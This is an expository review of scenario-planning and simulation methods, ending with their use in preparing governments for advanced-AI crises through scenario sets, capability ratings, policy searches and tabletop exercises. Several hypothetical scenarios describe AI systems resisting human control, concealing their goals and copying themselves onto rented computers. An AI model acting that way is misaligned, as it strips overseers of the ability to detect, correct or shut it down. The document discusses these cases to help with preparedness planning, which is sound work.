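Abdelwahed and colleagues chose not to use a language model to write scenarios, because the stories these models write read smoothly but often contradict themselves or include invented facts. Their program, Polyscene, builds stories by logic. The analyst lists the events that could happen, what each one requires and changes, and what each actor wants. Polyscene then searches for every different ending it can reach within a set number of events and returns one story for each. An actor's actions must serve its aims or respond to something another actor did. Polyscene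 does not rank the stories by likelihood, so it does not favor familiar futures.

Abdelwahed and colleagues started Polyscene from the situation on 1 January 2021 and compared its stories with the events of the next five years. One test covered six countries and 65 types of event, with up to five events in each story. Polyscene found eight endings, and five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war in at least one of them. Those five included all three pairs that actually fought in that period: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States.

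Picking five of the 15 pairs at random would include all three real wars only about 2% of the time. However, the starting data account for much of this success. Only seven pairs were hostile or tense at the start, and every war, real or simulated, involved one of them. Picking five of those seven at random would include all three real wars 29% of the time. Abdelwahed and colleagues also built the model after the wars had begun, which could have influenced their choices even though they drew on older sources.

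In a second test, on shipping, some stories had the right outcome but the wrong cause. In Polyscene's story, a blockage closed the Suez Canal. Container ships did avoid the canal from December 2023, but because of attacks in the Red Sea. A manufacturer that kept extra parts would have benefited whatever the cause, but one that used the story to choose a signpost would have watched for blockages and missed the attacks.

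Polyscene also missed the European factory stoppages of January 2024, because its stories would have needed more than five events to reach them. It could not include the rail service that carried cargo across Panama during a drought, because nobody had added rail transport to its model. A language model might help fill such gaps by suggesting events to add. Pei and colleagues describe systems in which language models translate plain descriptions into formal planning languages, including the one Polyscene's analysts use. Polyscene could then check whether the suggested events fit together, but people would still have to check whether each one could happen.

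### Plausible behaviour and tested behaviour

A language model can give a fluent reason for a choice that no real person would make. In a 2025 study, Li and colleagues found that this could make a simulation harder to use. The simulated people talked and acted plausibly even when their setting lacked important details, so planners struggled to judge when they could rely on the results. By contrast, the limits of a crude model are easy to see when its simulated people walk through walls.

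Tests against human data give mixed results. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and others interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and used the transcripts to create a language-model agent of each person. The agents matched people's answers to a social survey 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. In 2025 Marcel Binz and others introduced Centaur, a language model they had trained further on more than ten million choices from psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models in nearly every experiment.

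These results show that language models can imitate people well when given detailed data about those people or about similar choices. WhatIf had neither kind of data. It generated its crowd from estimates of who attends the ceremony and used a general-purpose language model with no added training on evacuations.

Another 2025 study, by Li, Shirado and Das, found biases in the decisions of language-model agents. The differences between social groups were in the same direction as in studies of real people, but much larger. If WhatIf exaggerated how readily older people follow instructions, for example, planners might put too few volunteers near older people's seats.

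The comparison with the graduation ceremony was also a test against human behaviour, and the simulation passed, but it mainly tested the engine that moves people. At the end of a ceremony, nearly everyone wants to leave, and the layout of the stadium largely determines how fast they can. Few of them have to decide whether to believe a warning or run towards danger to find a friend, and planners would want a language model to simulate those decisions. The orderly crowds in WhatIf's shooting scenario suggest that a simulation that is reliable for an ordinary day may not be reliable for an emergency. WhatIf is a different system, though, so its failure does not prove that the earlier simulation would have made the same mistake.

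Researchers could test the simulated expert panel more directly by having a language model fill in a blank copy of a cross-impact table that human experts had already completed, then comparing the scores. The table would have to be unpublished, because a published one might be in the model's training data.

### Learning from a simulation that is wrong

Li and colleagues argue in the WhatIf paper that an inaccurate simulation can still help, as long as experts can see why it is wrong. They do not propose using WhatIf for forecasts or final recommendations. Their evidence comes from moments when simulated people surprised the planners. One planner saw people ignore an announcement and walk towards an exit near a fire. The planner was frustrated at first, but then recognised that expecting people to obey had been a bias in their planning. Finding that simulated people formed orderly groups because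 they were waiting for agreement also led planners to explain how they thought people would react to a shooting.

The argument is strongest when planners can check a discovery without the simulation. They can walk around the stadium to confirm that only one exit has a ramp, or read reports of past incidents to find out whether crowds ignore announcements. The argument is weaker when planners use a simulation to compare plans. They can't tell by inspecting the stadium whether one arrangement of police would save more lives than another, and the simulation's comparison is reliable only if the simulated people behave like real ones.

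Experts can also learn only from errors they notice. The planner questioned the orderly crowds because he or she expected panic, but would probably have accepted a wrong result that showed it. That expectation may be mistaken, since disaster researchers have long reported that people in danger panic less than officials expect and often stay with their relatives. Survivors' accounts or video of real incidents could help settle the question, but interviews with simulated people could not.

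The reasons that simulated people give for their choices are also less informative than they look, because the same language model generates them and they may not describe what produced the choice. For the orderly groups, the researchers could find a matching rule in the software. When a choice came from the language model alone, they would have no rule to check.

Li and colleagues (2025) expect these simulations to be most useful when planners can observe a routine version of the situation, control the things they want to change, and judge the results in practical terms. Railway stations and hospital wards often meet these conditions, but long-term climate adaptation, the kind of decision most DMDU methods were developed for, often does not. Planners cannot watch a town respond to fifty years of rising seas and then correct the simulated residents. For such decisions, they have better reason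 to use a language model to draft a model that they can inspect, change and run under many possible futures.

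## Planning for advanced AI with these tools

Officials who plan for advanced AI have to prepare for systems that nobody has built yet. Experts' estimates of when such systems will arrive differ by orders of magnitude, as Mengesha, Collins and colleagues note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026). People also disagree about what the systems would do and how much economic growth is worth giving up for safety. Planning for advanced AI therefore meets all three parts of the definition of deep uncertainty.

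### Why AI is a hard case

AI changes faster than most plans do. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites tests of the longest software task that AI can complete on its own about half the time. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. The Office wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023, published them in April 2025, and had rewritten them all by June 2026.

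The causal links are also in dispute. The new scenarios generally assume that people will use AI more as it becomes more capable, but the Office concedes that laws, culture or limited access could keep use low, which would also reduce job losses.

The Colorado River states could at least test their ideas in the same river model. There is no accepted model of how AI developers, governments and the public affect one another, and little history to check one against.

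Important variables may also be missing. The 2023 scenarios had no separate factor for job losses, and the Office added one in 2026. Public trust still has no factor of its own, although the Office says it could be one of the most important influences on how widely people use AI.

### Proposals for an exploratory model

Writers on online forums have proposed using DMDU methods for AI governance since 2022. The most detailed proposal starts with an agent-based model of AI developers, regulators and the public. Its uncertain factors include how fast AI improves, how many laboratories work in secret and how willing the public is to push back. Governments could use levers such as licences, audits and tracking of advanced chips. A many-objective search would then generate combinations of levers and score them on safety, fairness and the economy.

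The hard part would be writing the agents' rules. Analysts might disagree, for example, about whether developers would respond to audits by testing more carefully or by moving abroad. They could run the model both ways, but a model of AI governance would involve dozens of such disagreements.

Another writer proposed a shared model that think tanks could adapt to test their plans against shocks such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, but warned that organisations using the same model might all make the same mistakes. Neither writer built a model, and the second knew of nobody else who had. Researchers have instead applied parts of the DMDU approach that don't require a simulation of the whole system.

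### Rating what a government could do in a crisis

Mengesha and colleagues asked what capabilities a government would need in a range of AI crises. Defence planners already work this way. They look for capabilities that would help against many threats, rather than preparing for the most likely one.

The researchers chose four types of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each type, they fixed three either-or questions in advance. For cyberattacks, they asked whether anyone intended the harm, whether access to the technology was concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acted without human approval. Three questions give eight combinations for each type of crisis, or 32 in all. The researchers looked for scenarios to fit these combinations and preferred more severe scenarios when several fitted. The paper gives the total as 28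 scenarios in one place and 29 in another.

This procedure makes a lopsided collection of scenarios less likely, such as the 15 national scenarios that American emergency planners used. Twelve of those involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. But the researchers still chose the crises and the questions, and they acknowledge that another team would have chosen differently.

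They listed 65 capabilities, such as cutting off a deployed AI system, and rated 13 of them. For each scenario, they asked whether it created a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise the capability in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then rated the capability's effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

When different decision rules were applied to the same ratings, most ranked mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. The researchers suggest that if a fuller study confirms this, governments could act before agreeing on how much risk to accept. However, the rules agree partly because most of them set the same minimum for effectiveness. The order changed under a stricter rule that counted only capabilities able to alter the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that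 standard in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed system.

The team rated 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable in some loss-of-control scenarios, so a government with 11 of them might still fail. This is a useful warning against funding capabilities one at a time. But the team relied on its own ratings, with at most two per capability, and ran no simulation to check them. Rating all 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios would take 1,820 assessments, each with up to five answers.

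### Searching two billion combinations of policies

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer search for policies against three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested the actions considered, such as having news publishers disclose any use of AI. The 31 actions against political manipulation can form just over two billion combinations.

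For each combination the program tried, a language model rewrote three short stories about the harm as if the policies were in force. A language model then rated how severe and widespread the harm was before and after. In simplified form, the score for a combination *P* is

*F*(*P*) = *αM* − *βC* + *γD*

where *M* is the fall in rated harm, *C* is the total cost, *D* is the average public support for the actions, and *α*, *β* and *γ* are weights that the user chooses. The researchers judged the costs themselves and put all three quantities on a common scale. The program then worked much like a many-objective search, but looked for the highest single score.

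| Weights on harm, cost and support | Average number of actions | Average fall in severity (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1.28 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 5 | 1.58 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 3 | 1.67 |
| 50%, 0%, 50% | 7 | 1.73 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 11 | 1.76 |

Equal weights produce such short lists partly because, in the formula, every extra action adds to the total cost, while public support is an average and does not grow with the number of actions. It is more surprising that three actions achieved 95% of the fall in severity that eleven did. The other eight may add little, or the language model may write a much more positive story as soon as it has any sensible policy to include.

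To check the language model's ratings, Barnett and colleagues had 109 people rate 18 stories. The model's and people's ratings had a correlation of 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for how many people the harm affected. This is good evidence that the model can imitate readers' reactions to a story, but it does not show that a policy would work. The researchers say that they measure perceived harm.

Unlike a stress test, the search chooses among billions of plans but tries them in only three stories about each harm.

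### Scenario sets and exercises

More than 70 experts helped the UK Government Office for Science create its 2023 AI scenarios. The team listed all 32 combinations of five uncertainties, each with two extremes, and removed those that made no sense. The experts then chose five of the remaining 13 by vote. The 2026 set has six uncertainties and five scenarios. They range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI adds little to growth, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work and resists human control. The Office gives no likelihoods and leaves out any action by the UK government, so that officials can test their own policies.

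Other organisations have published similar sets of scenarios. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* has four. The Centre for Future Generations' *'Business-as-usual' AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis* presents five for the next decade, all of which involve significant transformation. Five scenarios from one team cannot show that a business-as-usual future is impossible, because the team may have made the same assumption in each.

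Officials have also rehearsed AI crises. In a RAND series, participants play senior members of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to a crisis involving advanced AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the same scenario. Repeating a scenario is good practice because a problem that stops four different groups probably comes from the government's arrangements rather than one group's mistakes. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes capabilities such as early warning of biological threats.

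*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as cabinet members. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by the research institute CIGI, draws on a full-day exercise that CIGI held with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI companies have also made worst-case plans, including for a public revolt.

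SecurityWeek reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA led a four-hour exercise with more than 50 AI experts. CISA planned to put the lessons into a playbook and then, unlike most exercise organisers, to test the playbook in a second exercise.

### Comparing the tools on incident reporting

The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require companies to report serious AI incidents, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Suppose an official is drafting a similar law that gives developers three days to report to a new government office.

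The UK scenarios would help the official find the law's hidden assumptions. In "Open Frontier", many people use AI models that anyone can download and run, so the developer may never hear about an incident. In "Take-Off", AI systems conceal their goals, so the developer may not know there is anything to report. The official could not use the scenarios to estimate how common either problem would be.

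A tabletop exercise might include a report, arriving at nine in the evening, that an AI system has copied itself onto rented computers. The participants would find out who reads the report and whether that person can order the cloud company to shut the computers down. Mengesha and colleagues argue that reporting laws are written as if an office exists that can trace and contain an incident, but do not specify who would do so. An exercise can quickly expose that gap, though it would not show whether companies would report honestly.

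Rival models could help the official encourage honest reporting. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen each year, and companies notice half of them and report 80% of those, so the office gets 400 reports. A large fine for hiding incidents might raise the share they report to 100%. In one model, companies still notice half the incidents, so the office gets 500 reports. In the other, companies look less hard, notice only 30%, and send 300. The fine increases the number of reports only if companies still notice more than 40% of incidents. The official could therefore combine the fine with a duty to monitor for incidents, without settling which model is right.

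Those numbers are invented, and nobody has good figures for how many incidents companies miss. The exercise is probably the best place to start for a new law, because it is cheap and can be done without those figures.

### Forecasts or robust measures

The case for forecasting is that governments have limited budgets and cannot prepare equally for every scenario, so they need to judge which ones are more likely. Planners who leave out probabilities still weight possible futures through the mix of scenarios they include, as Mengesha and colleagues accept.

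Forecasts also help with timing. If the length of task that AI can complete kept doubling every three months from February 2026, it would reach 2,000 hours, about a year's work, around the start of 2028. If each doubling took seven months, it would be a little over 100 hours by then. Even that wide range is more useful to an official deciding when to hire staff than five scenarios that aren't ranked by likelihood.

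Mengesha and colleagues reply that governments often prepare too narrowly for the threat they expect. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a virus that people could spread without having symptoms, such as the one that causes COVID-19. The researchers would start with cheap measures that help in many crises, such as naming a lead agency for each type of crisis and checking the government's contacts with AI companies and allies.

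The reply is convincing for cheap measures. For expensive ones, officials can calculate how likely a crisis would have to be to justify the cost. An emergency team that costs $50 million a year and would prevent $10 billion of damage in a crisis is worth having if the yearly chance of that crisis is above 0.5%. Experts who put the chance at 1% and 20% could both support the team. If another expert says 0.1%, the officials have to decide whose forecast to trust.

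### Measures, triggers and decisions

The Colorado analysts could count a plan as failing when Lake Powell fell below 3,500 feet. AI policy has no comparable standard, and the two 2026 studies relied on ratings instead. Officials could set some standards now, such as tracing a reported incident to its source within 24 hours, and test them in exercises. It would be much harder to agree on what counts as failure when AI changes jobs or elections.

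Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already set triggers, which are levels of dangerous capability at which they will require stronger safeguards. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) objects that these triggers work only inside each company. He proposes a public registry in which companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. They might forfeit a bond if they failed to act.

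Mengesha also explains why companies may resist. Vague plans preserve their bargaining power, false alarms damage a trigger's credibility, and someone has to keep funding updates to the indicators. Work on indicators has at least begun. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) covers warning signs that people are losing control of AI.

Lead times are a further difficulty. Suppose a law takes 18 months to pass and the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every three months. That length would grow 64-fold before the law took effect. To have the law ready before AI could do 2,000-hour projects, officials would need to start when it could do 31-hour ones. At that pace, AI reached this point around June 2026. With so little warning, governments have good reason to prepare emergency powers instead of waiting for a trigger.

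There is also no evidence that any of this work has changed a decision. The Government Office for Science says departments have used its earlier scenarios to stress-test policies, but its account of that use doesn't mention any policy that changed. Neither 2026 study included a test with the officials who would use its results. The UK could run such a test through its National Capabilities Assessment, which covered 23 emergency response capabilities in 2026. Officials could list the AI capabilities they would fund, rate them against a set of scenarios, and see whether their choices changed.
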